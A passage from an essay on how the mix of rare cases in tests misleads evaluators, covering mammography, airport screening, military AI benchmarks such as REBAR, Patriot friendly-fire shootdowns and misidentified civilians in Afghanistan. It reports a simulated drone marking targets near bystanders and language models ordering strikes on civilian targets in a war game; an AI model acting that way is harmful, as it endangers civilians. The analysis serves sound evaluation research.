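The mammography figures show how misleading the result can be. Suppose a hospital tests its radiologists on a set in which half the women have cancer, and they miss 12% of the cancers, as in the laboratory. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. At that prevalence, the hospital would expect its radiologists to miss 36 to 48 cancers for every 100,000 women screened. If they missed 30%, as in the clinic, the number would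 be 90 to 120.

The overall error rate would not reveal that the radiologists' miss rate was two and a half times as high in the clinic as in the laboratory. In the laboratory, the overall error rate was 19.5%, the average of 12% misses and 27% false alarms. At a field prevalence of 0.3%, the clinic's rates give an overall error rate of 20.0%, almost all of it false alarms. A hospital that compared only those two totals would think its exercise very accurate.

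Staging extra rare cases and then reweighting the score still works for software that judges each image separately with a fixed threshold, because earlier images do not affect its answer. When testing people, it is safer to keep the prevalence low and hide the test cases in ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did in the clinic. They suggest making this a routine quality check. The method is slow, and their study required invented patient records and a way to keep the test cases out of official reports. It would be much harder to use on a military patrol, where soldiers who mistake a planted role-player for a real attacker may shoot him.

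Military exercises often present too many threats for the time available, which is the opposite of the clinic's problem. The experiment with 98% prevalence suggests that soldiers in such an exercise will be quick to recognise a weapon but also more likely to see one in the hands of an unarmed civilian. On a quiet patrol they would then miss more weapons but make fewer of those mistakes. This extrapolates from people looking at bags, who were in no danger and did not have to decide whether to shoot. A shooting simulator could test the effect directly by presenting the same armed and unarmed figures in different proportions. It would measure the effect only for the soldiers and proportions tested, so a commander could not assume that the effect would be the same size in another unit.

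Rarity can make people more likely to see something as a threat. In prevalence-induced concept change, people who see fewer clear examples of a category start to include milder ones, so a guard who rarely meets a threatening person may come to find ordinary behaviour threatening. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts this with the low-prevalence effect, in which rarity makes people more reluctant to report a threat, and examines whether feedback helps explain the difference. Exercises usually give much more feedback than guard duty, where a sentry who lets a disguised combatant through may never find out.

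The problem extends to people who work with AI. A research grant listed on Grantome, a database of funded projects, proposes to test whether low prevalence is part of the reason AI tools for reading medical images have helped less in practice than theory predicts. Low prevalence could reduce the benefit by increasing the share of flags that are false alarms. For example, a tool might flag 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy images. In a test set where half the patients have cancer, 90% of its flags would be correct. In screening, with three cancers per 1,000 women, fewer than 3% would be. The tool is equally accurate in both settings, but a radiologist who has dismissed thirty false flags in a row may well dismiss the next one too. Neither a test of the tool alone nor a test of the radiologist and the tool together at 50% prevalence could reveal this effect.

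### Using extra targets to keep people alert

If people find targets better when they are frequent, adding targets might improve their searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises experiments from 2007 in which Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of searches with many targets and immediate feedback increased the detection of rare targets. False alarms also rose, which suggests that the bursts had mainly lowered people's criterion for reporting a target. Scientific American compares the burst to a booster shot and says it worked "at least for a while".

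Becker and colleagues tried spreading out the extra targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. Adding 50 searches with feedback raised detection in the ordinary searches. The improvement was about the same whether students did the extra searches in a single burst, with a T in half of the displays, or at random intervals, with a T in every display. False alarms remained very rare, unlike in the 2007 experiments, perhaps because a T is hard to confuse with an L when looked at directly.

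The benefit was limited to the kind of target that the students had practised. In a second experiment, they looked for both Ts and Os. When all the extra targets were Ts, detection of Os did not improve. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested an explanation, because students looked first at shapes that resembled the more common extra target. With the extra searches, they failed to look at 12.5% of the targets, down from 17.8%, but they inspected no more items before giving up. An exercise full of men with rifles may similarly teach soldiers to look for rifles but make them little more likely to notice a hidden grenade.

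A fourth experiment tested whether people need to be told about their mistakes to improve. Feedback helped, but even without it the students became better at finding the kind of target that made up most of the additions. An exercise could therefore raise detection while it lasts, even if the trainers never discuss what the soldiers missed. If the improvement lasted into the field, the high score would reflect how well the soldiers detect targets there. But Becker and colleagues measured the improvement during the same block of searches, so their results do not show how long it would last without the extra targets.

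Airports avoid that question by showing screeners false threats continuously. Many countries require a system called threat image projection, which inserts a false gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and notifies the screener that it was false immediately after a correct detection. The system is mainly used for training and monitoring, and screeners whose monthly results are too low must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the gain came from the false images.

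CREST, a British research centre on security threats, warns in a guide that unrealistic false images can be counterproductive because they give screeners another kind of target to look for. It adds that showing false images in short bursts works as well as inserting them at random. In a doctoral thesis on airport screening, Godwin (2009) concluded that performance could improve if screeners saw more dummy items or if each searched for only one kind of target.

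The case for doing the same in medicine is weaker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested inserted cancers in a simulated screening task and found no convincing gain in sensitivity over having two people read each image. When the tumours were more realistic, inserting them raised both hits and false alarms. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists who had completed a training set with immediate feedback found more cancers in the next set but also wrongly recalled more healthy women. The two sets contained different cases, so the images may explain part of the change. In breast screening, where more than 99% of women are healthy, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate means many unnecessary follow-up examinations for each extra cancer found.

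## Simulated tests of military AI systems

Testers who use computer simulations have little reason to leave out rare cases they know about, since adding one usually takes little effort. Yet recent published tests contain very few people or objects that look like something else.

REBAR, the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, is the most fully developed of these tests. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) present it in *REBAR* as a way to score how well an autonomous system keeps to ethical and legal rules. DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency, funded the work. Several authors work at the software company Kitware, which also has a $3.9 million contract under DARPA's ASIMOV programme. DARPA describes the programme as groundwork for a benchmark for future autonomous systems. Kitware says it wants to assess a system's adherence to U.S. military ethics in simulation before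 anyone considers the system for real use.

### How REBAR sets difficulty and gives scores

REBAR starts from five principles, which are that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Nobody can measure these directly, so Diller and his co-authors divide them into 43 testable attributes, such as object detection, then into 121 behaviours, and finally into 135 "observables". A program can check each observable in the simulation's logs, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle.

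The tester describes a mission in ordinary prose, which can include ranges, such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A large language model turns this description into a specification, and other software generates up to tens of thousands of variations. The system under test then carries out the mission in a photorealistic simulator, and REBAR marks each observable as passed or failed. The tester chooses the pass mark. In one example, a drone passes if it detects a vehicle in at least half of the frames that show it.

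Each observable also has a difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100. In the vehicle-detection example, difficulty depends on time from solar noon, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. The easiest of these factors sets the difficulty of the whole scenario. A flight at 3,000 metres, five hours from noon, with some fog and very light rain has a difficulty of only 20, because very light rain is rated 20.

This rule gives a conservative measure of successes, since a drone gets no credit for coping with fog if the rain was light. It is much less suitable for interpreting failures. A drone that misses a vehicle from 6,000 metres in heavy rain and thick fog at noon is recorded as failing at a difficulty of 10, the lowest in the example, only because the sun was high.

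The scoring has a stranger effect. In the paper's example, one attribute depends on three observables with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable of difficulty 30 | Passed | Failed |
| Observable of difficulty 50 | Passed | Passed |
| Observable of difficulty 80 | Passed | Passed |
| Score | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 66% |

The score is the lowest difficulty among the observables that the system passed, and confidence is the share of observables that it passed. In the second run, the system failed the easiest observable, so its score rose from 30 to 50. Its other results were the same, but a reader who saw only the scores would conclude that it did better. If it had also failed the observable of difficulty 50, its score would have risen to 80, with a confidence of 33%.

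Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately, and they report both numbers. That makes the scores usable, but confidence is an average, so a serious failure can barely lower it. If a system passed 134 observables and always failed the one about bystanders, its confidence over all 135 would still be above 99%. Reporting each attribute separately avoids this problem, as Diller and colleagues do for five attributes in their demonstration.

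### The drone that marked targets near bystanders

The demonstration used a small drone with software the team had written. The drone receives the approximate location of a target, such as a mobile radar, flies there, searches the area in parallel strips and marks the target when it finds it. The team ran it in 215 simulated configurations.

The drone was good at classifying civilians, enemies and other objects, and it usually accomplished its mission. But it was bad at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in configurations that REBAR rated as easy. A buyer who looked only at mission success would have missed this weakness and approved the drone, but Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not be deployed where civilian bystanders are likely.

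The drone could recognise bystanders, so its main fault was probably in how it made decisions rather than in what it detected. The paper names three conditions for engaging a target: enough confidence in the detection, sightings from several angles, and the same label in consecutive frames. None of them concerns people nearby, so the fault may follow directly from how the team programmed the drone. A buyer who cannot inspect the software could still discover the fault from the test. However, a configuration with a low difficulty rating may have been easy in only one respect and had civilians very close to the target.

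Four factors varied between configurations:

- the direction of approach (north, east, south or west);
- concealment (two levels);
- the density of civilians (three levels);
- the proximity of civilians (three levels).

None of these makes a person look like something he is not. The paper does not define concealment, but it most likely means how much of the target is hidden from view. A half-hidden radar gives the drone too little evidence, and a second look from another angle may be enough to identify it. Disguise is a different problem, because a fighter in farm clothes gives the drone misleading evidence, and more looks would probably only increase its confidence that he is a farmer. The drone's rule about several angles and consistent labels is therefore a sensible precaution against poor visibility but offers little protection against disguise.

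The good results for telling civilians from enemies apply only to people whose appearance matches their status. The tests did not include disguised combatants, so the results don't show how high the error rate could be for them.

The four listed settings combine in only 72 ways, so many of the 215 configurations must have shared the same settings and differed in some way that the list leaves out. By the rule of three, 215 independent cases without an error would put the error rate below about 1.4%, but 72 would only put it below about 4.2%.

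REBAR's design does not rule out disguise. A tester could add a figure in civilian clothes with a weapon under his coat, and an observable for how the system responds when the weapon appears. However, Diller and colleagues acknowledge that building and updating the list of observables is highly labour-intensive and requires people who know both robotics and the field of use. Testers with a limited budget will be tempted to generate another thousand variations of the existing scenarios, which costs much less but adds no new class.

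### Language models in a simulated war

Armies are also considering language models as planning aids, and testers can give these models a war scenario as text. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all now out of date, play out an air war between fictional countries. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could send messages and take up to three other actions per turn. Each model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

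Drinkall wrote the scenario, the descriptions of the countries and the list of 30 possible actions, adapting the method and code of an earlier study of escalation. The list includes 15 strikes, with five on civilian targets such as a hospital, five on military targets such as an airbase, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a railway station, which serve both civilians and armed forces. A third of the strikes therefore appear to break the law of war outright, and another third are legally ambiguous.

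| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with a civilian strike | Turns 1–4 with a civilian strike | Turns 10–14 with a civilian strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 33% | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 0.0% | 12.7% |

LLaMA-3.1, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4o mostly avoided strikes on civilian targets, but the law permits none. A model that filled every slot at random would have ordered about 43 per simulation. The difference in these strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically significant, but GPT-4o's count is not significantly different from either. All three models ordered strikes on dual-use targets much more often, about 15 to 17 per simulation.

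The last two columns show how much the length of an exercise can matter. Gemini-2.5 ordered no civilian strikes in the first four turns of any simulation, a total of 120 turns. A tester who stopped there could have used the rule of three to put the rate of civilian strikes below 2.5% of turns. In the last five turns, the rate was five times that limit. The limit was reasonable for the opening of a war, but a four-turn exercise would have left out the later turns, which are a different class of case. Region mattered less. It had no detectable effect on civilian strikes, though Gemini-2.5 ordered 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea.

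Drinkall warns that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression, since half of them were strikes. The study also had no human comparison group, so the results can't show whether officers with the same list would have done better.

The simulation tests whether a model will attack civilians, not whether it can recognise them. Every target has a plain label, and the description of the strike on a refugee camp includes extensive civilian harm. There are no hospitals that turn out to contain a command post or airbases that turn out to shelter families. The dual-use targets are ambiguous in law, but the simulation always identifies them. Drinkall acknowledges that uncertain information plays a large part in real military decisions and that the simulation omits it.

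The measure of civilian harm also has a sampling bias, which Drinkall introduced deliberately. He gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value, the average death toll of the three deadliest suitable events he found in a conflict database. The value for a hospital is 210, from events with 471, 100 and 60 deaths. By this measure, the average harm per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Because the values come from the deadliest events he found, they are useful for comparing models but not for predicting deaths, and Drinkall uses them only for comparison.

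### Shooting decisions with and without AI labels

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested people with a simulated AI aid. The Australian Army's research scheme funded the work. In 2024, 81 trainee officers each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team in 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee either clicked to shoot or let the clip run. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the other 27 saw darker, blurred versions.

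The researchers designed the clips with help from experts at the Australian Defence Force Academy and filmed role-players acting them out. Half of the 24 clips showed a camera or phone, and half showed a rifle or another gun. A third of the clips had correct labels like those image-recognition software produces, a third had wrong labels, and a third had none.

Labels made no statistically significant difference. Trainees decided correctly in 77.6% of the clear clips and 69.4% of the blurred ones. What the stranger was carrying mattered much more, as the researchers' estimates for clips with wrong labels show.

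| Object in the stranger's hands | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 94% | 87% |
| Camera | 32% | 20% |
| Gun (second series of clips) | 92% | 96% |
| Phone (second series of clips) | 86% | 74% |

The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers on real operations may encounter unfamiliar objects. By these estimates, trainees shot the person holding it about two-thirds of the time in clear footage. Without the camera clips, the exercise would have made the trainees look far safer than they were. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an article on the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the correct decision in these scenarios as obvious, which it was to the clips' designers but evidently not to most trainees who saw the camera.

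Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that trainees hesitated to shoot. They report 96.1% correct decisions in clear footage when the right choice was to hold fire and 68.9% when it was to shoot. That description can't be right, because half of the clips called for each choice, so the overall result would have been about 82.5%, not 77.6%. The numbers fit if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, trainees were too quick to shoot, since they shot in about 68% of clips although only half showed a weapon, and nearly a third of their shots hit someone harmless.

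The mix of objects therefore has a large effect on the score. Suppose one stranger in 20 is armed and the error rates from the clear footage carry over to the field. Trainees would be right about 87% of the time if all the unarmed strangers carried phones, but about 35% of the time if they all carried the unusual camera. In practice, the prevalence effect would probably change the error rates, since half of the clips showed a weapon.

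The mix of labels may also explain why labels had no effect. When a label appeared, it was wrong half the time, so it was sensible to ignore it. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake, and the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. The researchers suggest 80% reliability for future experiments. Their result is weak evidence about a tool that is right 99 times in 100, which soldiers might trust too much when it is wrong. The blurred round also had only 27 trainees. They were right in 72.2% of clips with wrong labels, 69.4% with correct labels and 66.7% with none, and in such a small group these differences could easily be chance.

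The clips came closer than REBAR to representing the disguised combatant. In the series with the rifle and the camera, three of the 12 clips showed someone in civilian clothes with a rifle, but he carried it openly, which made the case easier. Some trainees complained that the enemy was always obvious and that a real opponent would be stealthier. The exercise also left out armed civilians who were not enemies. Its briefing warned that there were such civilians in the area, but in every clip with a weapon the correct decision was to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend adding ambiguous and more discreet hostile behaviour to later experiments.

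### Cases that designers thought of

Newer tests of language models take their cases from military rules. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) draws 519 prompts from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the U.S. military's ethics regulation. It reports large differences between 21 models and systematic failures to follow the rules. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests leading commercial models in extreme scenarios for blind spots about international law.

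Military rules are a good source of rare cases because lawyers have spent a long time imagining them. The law of war covers fighters who pretend to be civilians, so a test based on it can include one. But a written question about such a fighter usually reveals the disguise. A model that reads "a fighter dressed as a farmer" only needs to know the rule, whereas a sentry must first work out that the man dressed as a farmer is a fighter. To test recognition, the question would have to describe only what the sentry can see and let the model decide whether to ask for more information.

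A simulation can show convincingly that a system handles a case badly, provided the designers included that case. REBAR's finding about bystanders would hold even if the simulation included every class of case in the wrong proportion, because it concerns performance within one class. Testers can also repeat the same case with several systems or, as REBAR allows, replace the camera's output with perfect information to find out whether the fault lies in perception or decision-making.

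A pass is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the system can handle the versions of a class that the designers simulated. An enemy has good reason to look for a disguise they left out. If REBAR's designers added ten kinds of disguised fighter and a drone recognised them all, an eleventh kind could still deceive it. More simulated flights with the same ten kinds would not reveal that weakness, but a combat record might, just as the combat record of the Patriot air-defence missile revealed failures involving friendly aircraft.

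## Air-defence exercises and combat records

Patriot is the U.S. Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. A battery's radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and a small crew in a van either decides whether to fire or leaves that decision to the computer. The Army introduced Patriot in the early 1980s to defend against aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War has used it mainly against ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Several official bodies then investigated how the crews had trained and what earlier tests had found, so this case allows an unusually full comparison of exercises with combat.

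### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting in 30 days of war. Patriot engaged all nine, and the board rated eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile. Patriot was not assigned a role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

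On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria for such a missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

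Eleven days later, two U.S. Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the U.S. Navy, an early-warning plane had reported them as friendly, but Patriot did not link that report to its own radar tracks. The computer classified the leading aircraft as a ballistic missile. An operator who had not examined the track ordered the firing units to switch to operate mode, and within seconds the system fired automatically and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named Patriot as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home, so the danger to friendly jets had been anticipated, even though such cases were rare.

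In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the battery's crew had left it on automatic to take cover, and it had targeted the F-16 first.

The two shootdowns were 18% of the 11 engagements U.S. Patriot units made in the war, but only one in every 20,500 of the 41,000 friendly sorties. These rates differ so much because of the mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles. If Patriot had faced 500 enemy missiles and 500 friendly flights with the same error rate per sortie, the chance of it shooting down any friendly aircraft would have been only about 2%. An exercise with that mix would almost certainly have made the system look safe for friendly pilots.

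The rate of one in 20,500 is rough, because many sorties probably never came within a battery's range while others passed several. Still, with mistakes this rare, testers could have learned little by simply counting them. By the rule of three, they would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistaken shot to show that the rate was no higher than in the war.

### What the crews had practised

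The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, which makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to question each track. In Iraq there were few missiles and many aircraft, so the same habit was much more dangerous.

The Ministry of Defence reached a similar conclusion about the Tornado. The Patriot crew were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The ministry estimates that they had about a minute to decide. Hawley's review for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of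 MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), puts the time at less than ten seconds. If that is right, more practice with false alarms might not have helped this crew much.

Hawley writes that the Army came to regard such crews as ready through unit evaluations that tested whether they could carry out routine drills. Crews who did the drills well believed they were competent for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The British finding that the crew were fully trained is consistent with this criticism, because the crew had met a standard that left out most of what they would see in Iraq.

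Preparation had also narrowed over time. According to an Army briefing on lessons from the war, quoted in Government Executive, Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had declined. The exercises had come to resemble the previous war, in which Patriot became famous for engaging Iraqi Scud missiles.

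*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command concluded the crew who shot down the Tornado had acted in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. If the same encounter had occurred in an exercise, an evaluator who judged crews only by procedure could have passed them and missed the problem.

### Warnings from earlier exercises

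Sampling bias is not the whole explanation, because the exercises included enough friendly aircraft to reveal the problem several times. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, quotes a military spokesperson as saying that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000. There were further simulated engagements of friendly forces in an exercise in April 2002, less than a year before the war.

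These results are striking because, at the wartime rate, an exercise with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5% chance of producing at least one mistaken engagement. Either Patriot made such mistakes more often in exercises than in the war, or the exercises contained unusually many difficult encounters. Either explanation would have given the Army good reason to investigate.

Testers also knew about the weakness in IFF. The Defense Science Board says that IFF's encrypted mode performed very poorly in Iraq and that many training exercises had shown the same thing. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's testing office, told Government Executive that joint tests had found communication problems in identifying friend or foe as far back as the early 1990s.

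Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown the computer misclassifying aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but no test checked whether they could. When test results showed human errors, officials often treated them as isolated training problems to fix later, then left most of them unfixed.

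Because the errors were rare, they may have been easier to dismiss. Two mistaken engagements in an exercise can look like bad luck, whereas 200 would not. But once more than one exercise had produced the same result, the Army's main problem was no longer a lack of evidence. A better mix of cases might have made the warning clearer, but it would not have forced anyone to act on it.

Other causes had little to do with exercises. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The British had a procedure for flying with a broken IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew theirs was broken. An exercise that included IFF failures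 with a cockpit warning would have tested the procedure without revealing that a crew might not know about a failure.

### Tests after the war

The Defense Science Board recommended that training include "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises" (quoted by Hawley). The Army updated Patriot's software to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq, and tested it with a unit that trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley's team observed the work. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test.

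The team also saw test planners rewrite events to work around what the crews could not yet do. This is a very direct form of drift toward training, because it removes cases from the test because the crews are not ready for them. Hawley says that problems with crew performance and training were nevertheless mostly ignored in the request to release the software. Such problems persist, he explains, because the programme manager must produce a plan to correct a hardware fault found in a test, but when a test reveals poor training, the Army's independent evaluator can only inform the commands responsible and cannot require a plan from them.

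The Pentagon's testing office asked for a more realistic mix of cases. Its report for fiscal year 2005, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, describes five flight tests between November 2004 and November 2005. Each presented one or two targets for Patriot to shoot down. Three tests succeeded and two failed. None of the descriptions mentions a friendly aircraft that the crew had to leave alone. This is understandable, because a live-fire test is meant to show whether the interceptor hits, and flying a manned jet in front of a battery that might fire at it would endanger the pilot.

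The office therefore recommended testing discrimination with one or two more simulators that could load the real Patriot equipment with realistic types and numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. It also recommended testing Patriot during joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft.

Repeating a small exercise many times improves statistical precision but can miss failures caused by crowding. The Army briefing on lessons from the war reported that, in earlier tests and exercises, aircraft transponders had jammed because too many systems were querying them at once. When this happens, the error rate for each friendly aircraft rises with the number of aircraft and batteries around it. A tester who flew ten aircraft past one battery on 100 separate days would record 1,000 flights but might never see this failure.

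Ten years later, the recommendation for large joint and coalition exercises was still open. In DOT&E's *Patriot* report for fiscal year 2015, the testing office judged that the Army had satisfactorily addressed 14 of 23 previous recommendations. It listed this one first among the remaining nine, in almost the same words as in 2005. The request for more simulators was not among the nine, so the Army may have met it.

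Three of the other open recommendations also concerned unrepresentative tests:

- The Army should test Patriot in flight against an anti-radiation missile target, to check the models and simulations.
- It should use test units whose soldiers vary in skill as much as soldiers in the field do.
- It should launch targets without announcing them, within longer time windows.

The first concerns the type of missile the crew thought they saw when they shot down the Tornado. The last matters because a crew who know roughly when a target will arrive do not have to stay alert through hours of ordinary traffic, and are unlikely to mistake that traffic for the target. DOT&E also found that, as in the two previous user tests, training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

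Adding friendly aircraft to the tests would not be enough to determine how Patriot should operate. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, and asked for more human control over firing. A crew that learned to be cautious in exercises full of friendly jets might fire too late in a heavy missile attack. The Army therefore needs results from exercises with many friendly aircraft and from exercises with heavy missile attacks, and a way to tell crews which kind of war they are in.

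### Warships and friendly or civilian aircraft

The U.S. Navy had faced a similar problem 15 years earlier. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Navy investigators found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward them. They concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew members to distort what the system showed.

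Lack of practice with civil traffic could have strengthened that expectation. To establish this, we would need to know how often airliners had appeared in the crew's exercises and in the tests of Aegis, and how those airliners had behaved. A few airliners on published routes would have been poor preparation for one that took off from an airfield shared with fighters and flew toward a ship in combat. But the investigation found that the computer on the Vincennes had the right information, whereas in both Patriot shootdowns the computer misclassified the aircraft. A test of Aegis alone could therefore have missed the crew's error, even with a representative mix of civil flights.

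The Vincennes case should at least have influenced later tests of Patriot. Specialists had discussed the case widely, and the ship's air-defence system worked in a similar way to Patriot. Yet Hawley found no mention of the case when he reviewed Patriot's human-factors assessments and test reports dating back to the mid-1980s. Airliners remain an obvious class to include in such tests. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the Patriot shootdowns alongside three airliner cases: Flight 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020.

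Plenty of experience with friendly aircraft does not guarantee safety either. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both aviators ejected safely. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* describes the cruiser as an escort of the carrier USS Truman, whose deployment also included the lost jet. An escort sees its carrier's aircraft constantly, so the crew is unlikely to have met too few of them.

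### Misidentified civilians in Afghanistan

Ground forces and aircrews also misidentify people. CNA reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which U.S. forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In these cases, forces deliberately attacked people they wrongly believed were fighters. Most of the rest were collateral damage, meaning civilians harmed by attacks on real targets nearby.

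The figure comes from analysis of incident records, but CNA gives it without the years or number of incidents covered. An earlier paper by the same analyst, Larry Lewis, helps to date the evidence. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013) calls misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and cites a 2010 study by Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard University. It also notes that reliable casualty numbers began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. The estimate of one half is therefore probably most trustworthy for 2009 and the years soon after, and much less so for the whole war.

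The records may also undercount these mistakes. A soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter and kills him will report a dead fighter, and the report will stay wrong unless somebody corrects it. Collateral damage is easier to recognise as civilian harm, because the attackers never thought the victims were the target. Lewis adds that it was difficult to check who had died after air strikes. The true share of misidentification could therefore be well above one half. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) later used several thousand incidents from military operations to describe how such harm happens, but a larger collection of reported incidents has the same weakness if unreported incidents differ from reported ones.

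Many of the victims were civilians who happened to look like fighters. In May 2011, soldiers at an outpost in Kunar province saw four people moving on a ridge near a place from which fighters had attacked them before. The soldiers had come under attack every day for the previous week. One of the figures seemed to have a weapon slung over the back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers assumed they were men. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and using their headscarves to carry it. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four, aged between 6 and 17.

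To prepare soldiers for that encounter, an exercise would need role-players who do innocent things that look threatening, such as digging beside a road or carrying a long tool, as well as open fighters, disguised fighters and obvious civilians. The week of daily attacks probably also made a false alarm more likely.

Misidentification covers several kinds of failure, and a better mix of cases would correct only some of them. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours before helicopters attacked them, causing 23 civilian casualties. Imagery analysts had correctly told the drone crew that children were present, but the crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground.

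From 2009, commanders of the international force in Afghanistan made more use of surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, which amounts to measuring part of the field mix. Training also changed. Preparation for avoiding civilian casualties had often consisted of a briefing by a legal adviser, but in the new U.S. training, troops practised on real incidents and rehearsed what to do at checkpoints. Civilian casualties caused by the international force fell, with no apparent harm to its missions. New rules on the use of force came in at the same time, so the decline does not show how much the training contributed. Lewis also found that lessons from checkpoints in Iraq had not reached Afghanistan, and that lessons about air strikes in Afghanistan had not reached NATO forces in Libya.

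### What combat records can show

Combat records can show that training did not match conditions in the field, and sometimes that the mismatch contributed to a death. The Tornado is the best example, because the Ministry of Defence could link the firing crew's training to how quickly they fired, and the quick shot to the loss of an aircraft that the computer would probably soon have reclassified. An investigator who found only that the exercises were unrealistic would have a much weaker case.

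Suppose that 90 of 100 air-defence units train on the wrong mix of cases before going to war, and that this has no effect on their accident rate. About nine in ten of the accidents that investigators examine will still involve such a unit. If investigators never examine the units without accidents, they could easily blame the training for all of those accidents. Real investigations select cases this way, because a board of inquiry meets only after a shootdown.

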